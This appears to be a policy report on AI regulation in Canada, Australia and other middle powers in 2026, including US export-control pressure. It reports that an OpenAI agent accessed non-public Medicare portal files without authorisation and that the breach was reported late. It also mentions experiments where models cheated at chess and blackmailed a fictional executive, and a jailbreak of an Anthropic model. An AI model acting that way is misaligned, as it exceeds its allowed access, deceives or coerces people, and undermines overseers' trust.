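Domestic capacity could improve safety more directly if Canada developed its own safer models. In September 2026, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in safe AI developed by Bengio and his non-profit laboratory, LawZero, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). LawZero hopes to build systems that are trustworthy by design and can oversee other companies' AI agents. The investment could be six times what the strategy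 gives the safety institute, but it pays for research that may not succeed, and no developer has to use the results.

The government also plans to own shares in some AI companies through a new C$500 million fund. The strategy calls Cohere one of a handful of frontier model companies in the world, though outside estimates put its training compute below the usual threshold for frontier models. If the government owned part of a Canadian developer, it would have a financial interest in any duties it imposed on that company. AIDA's critics made a similar objection to placing the regulator inside the industry department.

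**Coalitions** are meant to give Canada influence it lacks alone. In February 2026, Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance to share computing infrastructure and agree on common standards for evaluating models. Canada's institute is also working with Australia's on evaluation, and Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Carney has proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally and which he once chaired. The FSB cannot enforce its standards and relies on national regulators to apply them. Canada has no regulator for frontier models that could apply a technology board's standards.

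### What would the targeted laws do?

The government introduced two bills within two weeks of publishing the strategy, and neither had become law by early December 2026.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, comes closer to regulating AI developers. It would place a duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots, enforced by a new Digital Safety Commission. Each company would write a safety plan for the commission to assess. The commission could audit companies, issue orders and penalise those that disobeyed them, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

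Under the bill, a company would need a procedure for responding if, for example, a teenager told its chatbot about plans to hurt someone. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, cited the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which also led to direct talks between Ottawa and OpenAI. But the bill is about conversations between chatbots and their users, so it would not obviously require a developer to check whether an AI agent could break into a bank, or to secure the computers on which it tests the agent.

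MPs began debating C-34 on 21 October. The committee studying it has nearly finished hearing witnesses and will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The argument has mostly been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate speech, and much less about chatbots.

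C-34 also repeats one of AIDA's weaknesses by leaving key decisions for later. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counts roughly 50 that it leaves to the cabinet and to a commission that does not yet exist (Geist, 2026, *Regulator First, Rules Later*). One MP defended this by saying a bill that settled every issue would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist calls implausible (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects the changes to be several years away even if Parliament acts quickly.

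Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for companies, which dates from 2000. It would give people rights concerning automated decisions, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue. The bill was still before Parliament in September, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026). Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports Geist's estimate that it will not take effect until about 2030.

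### Is Canada a model for other middle powers?

Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* recommends Canada's approach to other middle powers. It argues that the number of rules a country has is a poor guide to how well it governs AI, and that it matters more whether the state itself acts through public rules that people can challenge. Canada does well by this standard, while the United States does badly because its federal officials have used purchasing decisions and export orders to control AI companies at their own discretion.

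The main evidence is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments. A department that wants software to help decide visa applications must first complete and publish an impact assessment. It must also tell applicants about the automation, explain decisions and give people a way to contest them. These requirements constrain the state in a way that AIDA would not have.

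However, the directive does not apply to companies. Just Security acknowledges that Canada has no clear oversight authority and no specific way to enforce the strategy against the private sector, and that companies may break voluntary promises under commercial pressure. It also accepts that middle powers can't regulate the foreign laboratories that build frontier models. It therefore argues that Canada has found the right principle and should extend it to industry.

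The critics say there is too little law to extend. Before the government introduced C-34 and C-36, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives wrote that Canada had gone to India's 2026 AI summit without "a functioning AI law". It cited a poll in which 85 percent of Canadians wanted AI regulated. The think tank argues that the government could also apply existing human rights, labour, consumer and competition law to AI, and does not claim that Canada needs an entirely new statute.

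Some of those laws already apply to businesses that use AI. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Quebec's privacy law requires companies to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. Federal and provincial privacy commissioners began investigating ChatGPT in 2023. So the phrase "no functioning AI law" is too sweeping if applied to every use of AI.

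It is much closer to the truth for frontier safety. Suppose a developer in San Francisco learns that criminals used its model to shut down a hospital's computers in Ontario, and that patients were hurt. Federal privacy law requires companies to report serious breaches of personal data under their control, but the developer never controlled the hospital's records, so it would have no breach to report. No other federal law appears to require it to tell the Canadian government. The strategy mentions "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents", but none of its planned actions would make reporting compulsory. If the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, the developer might have to report it to California, and Canadian officials could then learn of it from officials there.

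AIDA would probably have covered this case if the model fell within its scope, because people had suffered material harm. But its duties would have needed regulations before they took effect, so even if Parliament had passed the bill in early 2025, developers might not have had to report anything before 2027. Canada lost a head start on a reporting duty in January 2025, and neither of the bills now before Parliament appears to replace that duty.

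C-34 also poses a problem for the rule-of-law argument. If the cabinet and the new commission settle 50 important questions after the bill has passed, companies and citizens can't yet know what the law will require. The regulations would be public, and companies could presumably challenge the commission's orders in court. But ministers and officials would write the most important rules, with less scrutiny from Parliament than an ordinary bill receives.

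The government does not appear to have introduced any bill on frontier models in autumn 2026. Solomon called the growing appetite for AI regulation a "good thing" in September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he said the government took "all the risks seriously" and pointed to the safety institute's funding. A week later, he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

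## Why did Australia drop mandatory guardrails and then propose duties for frontier developers?

Australia's Labor government has changed course on AI twice. In September 2024 it proposed binding rules for high-risk AI across the economy, much as Canada had done. It shelved them in December 2025 and relied instead on existing law and a new safety institute. On 10 November 2026 it proposed binding duties again, but only for frontier developers. It has not introduced a bill, so these companies still have no AI-specific duties under Australian law.

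### Which foreign laws did the 2024 guardrails follow?

Ed Husic, then the industry minister, published a proposals paper on 5 September 2024 with ten guardrails for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI. They would have had to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and check the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and monitor them in use;
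5. make sure that people can oversee a system and step in;
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content;
7. let people challenge decisions that affect them;
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that a system meets the rules.

Several of these closely match the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which also require risk management, data governance, human oversight, record-keeping and a conformity assessment.

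The paper offered three ways to turn the guardrails into law. Under Option 1, Parliament would add them to existing laws one at a time, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might find its new duties in employment or discrimination law. Option 2 was a framework law that would define the guardrails once and amend other laws so that existing regulators could enforce them. Option 3 was a new AI act covering the whole economy, possibly with its own regulator. The paper cited the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed AIDA as examples of Option 3.

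The government also proposed to apply the guardrails to general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. It set no compute threshold, so a modest translation model might have faced the same requirements as the most capable system. The EU, by contrast, reserves its heaviest duties for models with systemic risk.

A Senate committee backed Option 3 that November. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended a law with a list of high-risk uses that explicitly included general-purpose models. The government did not respond until 1 April 2026, four months after it had chosen a different approach. Its response compared AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology (Australian Government, 2026).

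### Why did the government shelve them?

Both foreign models suffered setbacks after the paper came out. AIDA lapsed in January 2025, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's high-risk rules. Australia published its National AI Plan two weeks later, on 2 December, without the mandatory guardrails. Ministers are not known to have cited either event as a reason, but it had become harder to argue that waiting would leave Australia behind its peers.

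The government also had domestic reasons. Husic lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election, and his successor, Tim Ayres, put more weight on investment. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which independently advises the government on economic policy, urged it to pause the guardrails until it had checked existing laws for gaps. The commission thought AI-specific regulation should be a last resort because it could reduce the growth Australia expected from AI.

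The plan made a similar case, pointing to Australia's existing laws on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and medical devices, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses. If a clinic's diagnostic software missed tumours, for example, the medical device regulator could act without an AI statute. The government also thought its knowledge of AI was still changing. In a passage quoted in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, it promised to "respond to challenges as they arise". Ayres said he wanted Australia to be "a maker as well as a taker of AI".

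*Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025), an article by a Canberra journalist, concluded that the government had given business what it wanted. Competition for investment fits the evidence, though that motive is hard to distinguish from a sincere belief that existing law was good enough. Australia also joined a US-led agreement on AI supply chains later that month, but no public record shows that Washington asked it to drop the guardrails.

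Existing law covers a clinic that uses AI better than it covers a frontier developer. Australian regulators can act once a product harms a patient or misleads a customer, but none had the job of checking whether a company in California had tested its model, secured it or kept control of it during training.

### What can the AI Safety Institute do?

The plan addressed frontier risk mainly through the Australian AI Safety Institute, which received A$29.9 million. In a July 2026 speech, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the institute's three tasks are to test new models and applications, help regulators respond to new risks, and represent Australia in international work on AI safety. In *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month.

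Much of the Australian AI Safety Institute's expertise comes from abroad. Some of its staff used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute or Google DeepMind. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes that give it access to their testing methods and their knowledge of the risks of advanced systems. Australia could therefore build on the British institute's several years of experience.

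The institute has also started its own research, including a project with the non-profit Gradient Institute on what happens when many AI agents interact. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might pass a false invoice to its bank's payment agent, and neither company would see the whole problem. In another project, the national science agency, CSIRO, is studying how people can supervise and check very capable systems.

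But Charlton stressed that the institute was not a regulator. He wanted existing agencies to enforce the rules in their own fields, with new powers where they needed them. If the institute found a dangerous flaw in an American model, it could tell the developer and warn the government, but it could not order a fix.

### What was the government planning in July 2026?

On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI" in his speech *AI in Australia's interests* at the University of Sydney (Albanese, 2026). He hoped to bring the legislation to Parliament in early 2027.

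The standards he described were mainly for data centres. Operators would have to pay for their own new power supply and grid connections, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and limit their water use. Albanese also promised that no company could train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the creator's control. He did not propose that developers submit models for evaluation or report incidents. In the accompanying media release, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton listed "safety" among the requirements for companies but did not explain what it would involve.

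Albanese set up an Office of AI in his own department the same day to design the standards and coordinate ministers' work. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page also lists "unlocking" AI training in Australia among the office's tasks, so the same office is responsible for attracting developers and setting terms for them.

In August the leaders of the states and territories agreed that large data centres needed managing, and Parliament set up a joint committee on AI. The government consulted on the standards in September, the month it learned about the Medicare breach.

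### What happened at the Medicare portal?

The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system, and does not handle patients' claims.

- **18 June 2026:** An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to non-public files on the portal.
- **September:** OpenAI told the government about the breach and apologised for both the breach and its slow response. The government commissioned a rapid review.
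- **12 October:** The joint committee wrote to Albanese with early advice, citing the breach as evidence that Australia needed stronger safeguards.
- **10 November:** The government published the review, accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced the new duties for frontier developers.

The direct harm was small. Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said the data were aggregated and had since become public, according to EconoTimes. Marles still called the access and the delay in reporting it "completely unacceptable", as White reports.

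The breach exposed two gaps in the laws the 2025 plan relied on. No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to tell the government. Data breach laws mostly put that duty on the organisation that holds the personal information, but OpenAI was not the holder and the files contained no personal information. It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law, as Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) points out. One of Australia's main hacking offences applies only if a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. There may be no such person when a company's agent acts against the company's wishes.

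The review recommended that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which might close the second gap. Australia has had such an offence for foreign bribery since 2024, similar to a 2010 British law. A company commits the offence if someone working for it pays a bribe on its behalf, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar law for AI could hold a developer responsible for its agent's break-in unless the developer had taken proper precautions. Prosecutors would not have to prove that an employee wanted the break-in to happen.

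The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but two of them asked it only to *consider* mandatory incident reporting and to examine changes to criminal law. It could still decide against a new offence. It is more committed to incident reporting, because Albanese also included that in his six duties.

### The six duties and their nearest foreign equivalents

The Prime Minister's release of 10 November, *New Australian AI safety and security protections*, lists six duties for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. A new regulator would enforce them with help from the safety institute.

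| Proposed Australian duty | Nearest foreign rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls throughout development and deployment | EU, Article 55: protect the model and the computers that hold it | The Australian duty might also cover controls on what an agent can do |
| Identify and manage serious risks | EU, Article 55: assess and mitigate systemic risks | Australia has not defined a serious risk |
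| Allow independent evaluation | EU Code of Practice: use outside evaluators in many cases | The Code is voluntary; Australia's duty would be binding |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | New York's RAISE Act: report within 72 hours | Australia has set no deadline, but might cover more kinds of incident |
| Publish safety and security frameworks | California's SB 53: publish a framework and follow it | Australia has not said whether a company could be punished for breaking its own framework |
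| Meet updated standards as technology changes | EU, Article 55: evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods | Australia may want to update all its standards, not only those for testing |

The closest American match for independent evaluation is in Illinois, which will require annual audits from 2028. California and New York don't require a developer to let outsiders test its model.

The government is not known to have published a list of its foreign sources, so the similarities to foreign rules do not prove that it borrowed from them. The EU and California already had binding duties for frontier developers in force when Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space". His claim is easier to defend if it refers to combining outside evaluation, broad incident reporting and a specialist regulator in one national law.

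Australia has the most reason to write its own rules on incident reporting. Most of California's definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the Medicare breach probably would not have met it. The breach also did not clearly meet the EU's definition of a serious incident. If Australia copied either definition, developers might not have to report a similar breach. According to Associated Press, the government wants reports of "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. This would cover the breach, but the government will need to exclude trivial cases, such as an agent booking the wrong meeting room.

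A deadline of 72 hours after discovering an incident could also cause trouble, because a developer that rarely checks what its agents have done may have nothing to report for months. The duty would work better alongside a requirement to monitor the agents, which the government could include under security controls.

The six duties do not bring back the ten guardrails. The seventh guardrail would have given someone rejected by an employer's AI system a way to challenge the decision, and the new proposals contain nothing similar. The government is addressing such cases through a separate set of consumer safety priorities, which Ayres, Leigh and Charlton announced as an extension of existing protections.

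### How far did the incident cause the change?

The breach cannot explain the government's decision to pass some kind of AI law, because the government made that decision before it knew about the breach. OpenAI's agent entered the portal in June and Albanese announced the mandatory standards in July, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

Ministers were also already worried about frontier models. In his July speech, Charlton described experiments in which models had cheated at chess and blackmailed a fictional executive, and argued that governments had to act before the evidence of danger was complete. He compared AI in critical infrastructure to aircraft, which need certification before they fly. Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a summary on the independent MP's website, noted on 10 July that he was considering new regulatory powers.

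After September, the government changed its plans for who would have duties and who would enforce them. The July standards were mainly about data centres and copyright, and Charlton wanted existing regulators to handle safety. By November the government wanted duties for the companies that build frontier models, and a new regulator for them. The joint committee's work is evidence that the breach was one cause. Parliament created the committee in August, before the breach became public, but in its October letter the committee used the breach to argue for stronger safeguards. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

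Other events could also have led the government to propose these duties. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) connects the announcement to worldwide unease after several hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. Japan outlined similar duties later the same month, apparently without a comparable breach of its own government systems. Australia might therefore have proposed some duties for frontier developers even if the agent had never reached the Medicare portal.

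The breach probably explains the timing, the emphasis on reporting and much of the political support for a new regulator. It explains less about the other duties, such as publishing safety frameworks. A three-month delay in reporting a break-in would not lead a government to require those. Australia more likely borrowed that duty from California and the EU, which had already made such frameworks a normal part of frontier regulation.

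### What has the government not decided?

The government's documents describe frontier AI as the most advanced models available, according to Associated Press. They give no compute threshold or revenue test, so companies near the boundary won't know whether the law applies to them. The description could also exclude a model that trails the leaders by six months but can still break into a hospital's computers.

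Penalties would be "significant", but the government has not said how large. The review also proposed a criminal offence, which is separate from these penalties and might never become law.

The government has also set no date for introducing the duties. The Australian Council of Trade Unions, which supports them, describes them in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* as part of the standards legislation. If that is right, the duties could reach Parliament in early 2027 with the rules for data centres. But work on the data centre rules started earlier, and the government could decide to pass them first.

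The hardest question is probably how far the law would reach over models trained abroad. Albanese says it would apply to every frontier company operating in Australia. That plainly includes a company that sells subscriptions from a Sydney office, but it is less clear whether it includes a Chinese developer that has no Australian staff and lets anyone download its model.

The government must also choose whether the duties apply to a company or only to the models it sells. Suppose an American developer sells one model in Australia and tests a stronger one in Texas, and the stronger model breaks into an Australian government website. The developer might not have to report the break-in if the duties cover only models on sale. It would have to report it if the duties cover everything the company builds, but the Australian regulator would then need evidence about computers in another country. The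 EU act does not settle this question either.

Australia would have more control over training on its own soil. Xinhua reports that in October the joint committee recommended letting companies train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access. The committee's final report in November supported frontier training in the country, again with conditions, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The early-access condition would apply only to developers that chose to train in Australia, and a company that disliked it could build its data centre elsewhere.

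The committee made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that it supported the proposed regulator and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI. The government now has to respond to the recommendations.

### What does industry object to?

Businesses made most of their case against binding rules during the debate over the guardrails. They argued that an AI act would duplicate existing law, impose costs on ordinary users of AI and discourage investment. A retailer that bought a chatbot might have had to work out whether the chatbot was high-risk, then keep records and arrange an assessment, even though consumer law already made the retailer responsible for misleading answers.

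The narrower duties avoid much of this problem because they would place no new obligations on the retailer. They would place some on OpenAI, whose chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the joint committee in October that the company would support one of them, mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare breach. Opposing it would have been awkward so soon after OpenAI had apologised for its delay, and his statement doesn't show that the company would accept outside evaluation or large fines.

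Developers could still object to the cost of complying with another national regime, and the government has published no estimate of it. Reusing a Californian safety framework should cost little, but independent evaluation could cost much more, especially if the Australian regulator insisted on its own tests just before a release. Developers may also worry about "updated standards", since they can't budget for requirements that don't exist yet.

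Ministers reply that safety rules help investment by making people willing to use AI. Charlton called a lack of trust the greatest threat to Australia's success with the technology. Albanese argues that national standards will give investors certainty. He cites Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which other countries have followed, as proof that the country can set rules for global technology companies. But he conceded part of industry's case in July, when he said the government would not try to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then lose investment altogether.

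The argument about trust is plausible but hard to test before the law exists. Customers may care more about whether a chatbot protects their data than whether its developer has published a safety framework. The argument about certainty is weaker for now, because companies can't yet tell whether the law will cover them, what tests they must allow or how much a violation would cost.

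## How far does American trade and export policy limit the choice?

Most of the companies that Australia wants to regulate are American, and President Trump has repeatedly threatened countries whose rules cost American technology companies money. Canada scrapped a tax under such a threat, and Korea made a promise that appears to have stalled a bill on online platforms. Neither the tax nor the bill concerned frontier model safety, and the evidence that American pressure has shaped safety law is much weaker.

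### Tariffs and trade investigations

Canada's digital services tax is the clearest case of a government giving way. The tax took 3 percent of the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, retroactive to 2022. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025, and industry groups estimated that American companies would owe about US$2 billion. Champagne, by then finance minister, said that month that the tax would go ahead. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and threatened a new tariff within seven days. Two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed.

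Canada gained little from the concession. Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 percent on 1 August, and in October he ended the talks again over a television advertisement that Ontario had paid for.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) can also investigate a foreign rule under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. If it finds that the rule unfairly burdens American business, it can impose tariffs. In 2021 it announced tariffs on Britain and five other countries over their digital services taxes, but immediately suspended them to allow negotiations. Britain still had its tax after agreeing a trade deal with Trump in May 2025.

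### Digital promises in the Korean and Japanese deals

Korean legislators had long wanted a law to restrain dominant online platforms. Trump met President Lee Jae Myung at the White House on 25 August 2025 and within hours threatened tariffs on countries with digital regulations, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*. He also threatened to restrict those countries' access to American chips.

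In a November fact sheet on their trade deal, the United States and South Korea promised that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws on digital services. USTR's *Fact Sheet* gives as examples platform regulation and network usage fees, which Korean telecoms companies want to charge services such as Netflix for carrying their traffic. The pledge does not single out AI safety, but an American official could argue that an AI law also regulates digital services.

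Within days, Park (2025) reported that the Korean government and ruling party would probably put their platform bill on hold. The dispute continued, and in December the two countries postponed a meeting of their free trade committee, reportedly because of American complaints about Korean digital bills. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) has since become an exhibit in USTR's Section 301 file on Coupang, an American-listed retailer that does most of its business in Korea. A vague promise can therefore help American companies long after the talks that produced it.

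Japan's 2025 deal contains no comparable pledge on digital regulation. It sets a 15 percent tariff on most Japanese goods and covers rice, aircraft and Japanese investment in the United States. A separate, non-binding technology agreement from October 2025 supports pro-innovation AI policy and cooperation between the two countries' AI testing bodies. Japan's smartphone competition law, which mainly affects Apple and Google, took full effect that December.

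### Control over exports of chips and models

The US government can limit who buys advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into groups and let close allies buy unlimited quantities. Australia, Canada, Japan and Korea were in the group of close allies, but Singapore was not. The Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation". The rule was mainly meant to keep chips away from China, and a country could not have improved its position by weakening its AI safety law.

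Middle powers still depend on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Brookings expects that if middle powers tried to build their own capacity together, the US government might attach conditions to chip licences or use its security relationships to discourage them.

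On 12 June 2026 the US government extended export controls to AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 specialises in finding flaws in software, and Fable 5 is a version for general use with more safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

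Korean organisations had gained access to Mythos earlier that month through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use the model to secure their systems. They included Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and the government's internet security agency (The Korea Times, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models*). They had credentials but had not yet begun actively using the model, according to Herald Business, so the immediate damage was probably small.

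Accounts differ on why the US government issued the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique used to find only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Tom's Hardware connects the order to SK Telecom, whose access the White House had already asked Anthropic to revoke. The carrier has only seven employees in China, but its parent group has large businesses there. Korea's three main carriers denied any link to the order, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Neither explanation involves Korea's AI Basic Act.

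The order was also legally doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, eighteen days after imposing them.

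In Korea, the Office of National Security coordinated the government's response while the science ministry tried to establish the facts. The ministry also signed a memorandum with Anthropic that week. The two agreed to share information on cyber threats, and the company agreed to work with Korea's AI Safety Institute on testing models in Korean, according to Anthropic (2026). There is no sign that Korea offered to weaken its law to regain access.

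The main effect was to strengthen the case for Korean models. On 31 August Ha Jung-woo warned that export controls could return at any time and said Korea must keep its own ability to build frontier models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Choi Byungho, a professor at Korea University, thinks the US government is likely to use access as a bargaining chip (Asia Business Daily, *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*). The June order did not use access this way, because it named no concession Korea could make.

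Cooperating on safety did not protect Britain's access either. Its AI Security Institute had spent weeks helping to test Fable's safeguards before the model's release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. The US government may have little reason to hold back next time. Anton Leicht, who writes about middle powers, told Axios that no other country was close enough in chips or data centres to make the administration hesitate (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

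### Conditions on investment

Japan promised in 2025 to finance $550 billion of projects in the United States, and agreed that Trump could raise tariffs again if it refused to fund projects he selected. These terms commit Japanese money but don't set requirements for how Japan regulates AI.

The US government can also try to influence where its own companies invest. On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He said he had not yet told his own officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He singled out a planned data centre in Finland but gave no tax rate or starting date. A new tax would normally need a vote in Congress.

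Trump's stated reasons were China and jobs. "We want them to build it here," he said, according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). He had just lost midterm elections in which many voters were angry about data centres at home. Nothing suggests that he was responding to Australia's frontier duties, which Albanese had announced ten days earlier.

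The threat could even weaken the argument for light rules, because Trump did not offer to exempt countries that have them. If Canada kept its AI rules loose to attract a data centre like the one Meta is planning in Alberta, it could still lose the investment, and it would have imposed no duties on frontier developers.

Governments can also refuse American terms. In November 2026 the Philippines declined for the time being to sign a deal for new data centres that would have operated under American law, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*. It declined during a visit by Trump, after large protests.

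### What does Washington offer?

The American AI export programme, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is meant to make it easy to buy AI from the United States. Companies can offer chips, data centres, models and applications as one package, and federal agencies can help with finance and diplomacy. For example, a government could buy the computing power, model and security software for a hospital AI system together.

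The offer comes with a political message. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the American delegation promised allies "sovereign" AI while rejecting global governance (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who led the delegation, recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

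In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers should accept such imports because they cannot build frontier models themselves. He distinguishes three dangers. The supplier may raise prices, ration computing power when it is scarce, or cut a country off. A buyer can limit the first two by using several suppliers, but it can only soften the effects of a cutoff, perhaps by keeping secure domestic data centres and a less capable model in reserve. Leicht thinks a cutoff is unlikely because it would ruin the exporter's credibility, but the June order showed that an American official can impose one by letter, at least briefly.

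Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025, offers closer cooperation on minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Australia, Japan, Korea and Singapore joined at the start. Canada attended the launch only as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists Canada's absence among the criticisms of the group.

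At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 governments signed a statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". The text itself, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is milder. Its signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" that also produces secure and trusted AI. A government could sign the statement and still require developers to report incidents.

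Australia did something close to this. On 15 November 2026, five days after Albanese announced the six duties, Australia signed a further Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco, as did Japan, Korea and Singapore. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) reports that one of its proposed working groups will deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and another with AI security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no treaty-like obligations. Australian ministers evidently saw no conflict between the duties and the declaration, and no public American objection to the duties has come to light.

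Membership could become more demanding. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter that warns governments against joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which reported on the draft in August, could not establish whether it had been sent. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft never names China. If American officials sent the letter and interpreted it broadly, they could object to a group of middle powers writing its own rules for testing frontier models.

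### Does pressure decide safety law?

Governments have not dropped their frontier duties after American threats, and the most dependent allies have still proposed them. Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, about ten weeks after the digital pledge. Japan outlined a bill that includes penalties twelve days after signing the San Francisco declaration. Both countries rely on American troops for their defence as well as on American chips.

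Most of the decisions in favour of light rules also came before Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. By then, Japan's expert panel had advised against broad regulation, Korea's parliament had chosen its tiny fines, and AIDA had lapsed two weeks earlier. These governments knew Trump had won the election and may have anticipated his objections, but they were not responding to a threat he had made as president.

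Australia's retreat from its guardrails in December 2025 is harder to judge, because by then Trump had threatened countries over digital rules. But the Productivity Commission had already given the government a domestic reason for it in August. Australia also passed a law in November 2025 requiring large streaming services such as Netflix to pay for local programmes, despite complaints from the American film industry. So American pressure doesn't always succeed, even on digital trade.

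The US government has directly opposed a rule for frontier models at least once. In April 2025, its mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code three months later and has since begun to enforce the duties behind it. A country with a much smaller market than the EU's, such as Australia or Korea, might have given in.

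Money may partly explain why the US responds differently to safety rules and taxes. Canada's tax would have cost American companies about US$2 billion on a single day, while Korea's maximum fine is about US$20,000. Some developers also support limited duties. OpenAI told Australia's parliament that it would accept mandatory incident reporting, and Anthropic has asked Japan for clear rules. USTR has less reason to threaten an ally over a duty that American companies accept and that California already imposes on them.

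This could change as the duties become more expensive. Suppose an Australian regulator made a developer wait a month for an independent evaluation before releasing a model. The developer would lose a month of Australian sales and might ask USTR to call the rule a trade barrier.

### How could anyone tell coercion from preference?

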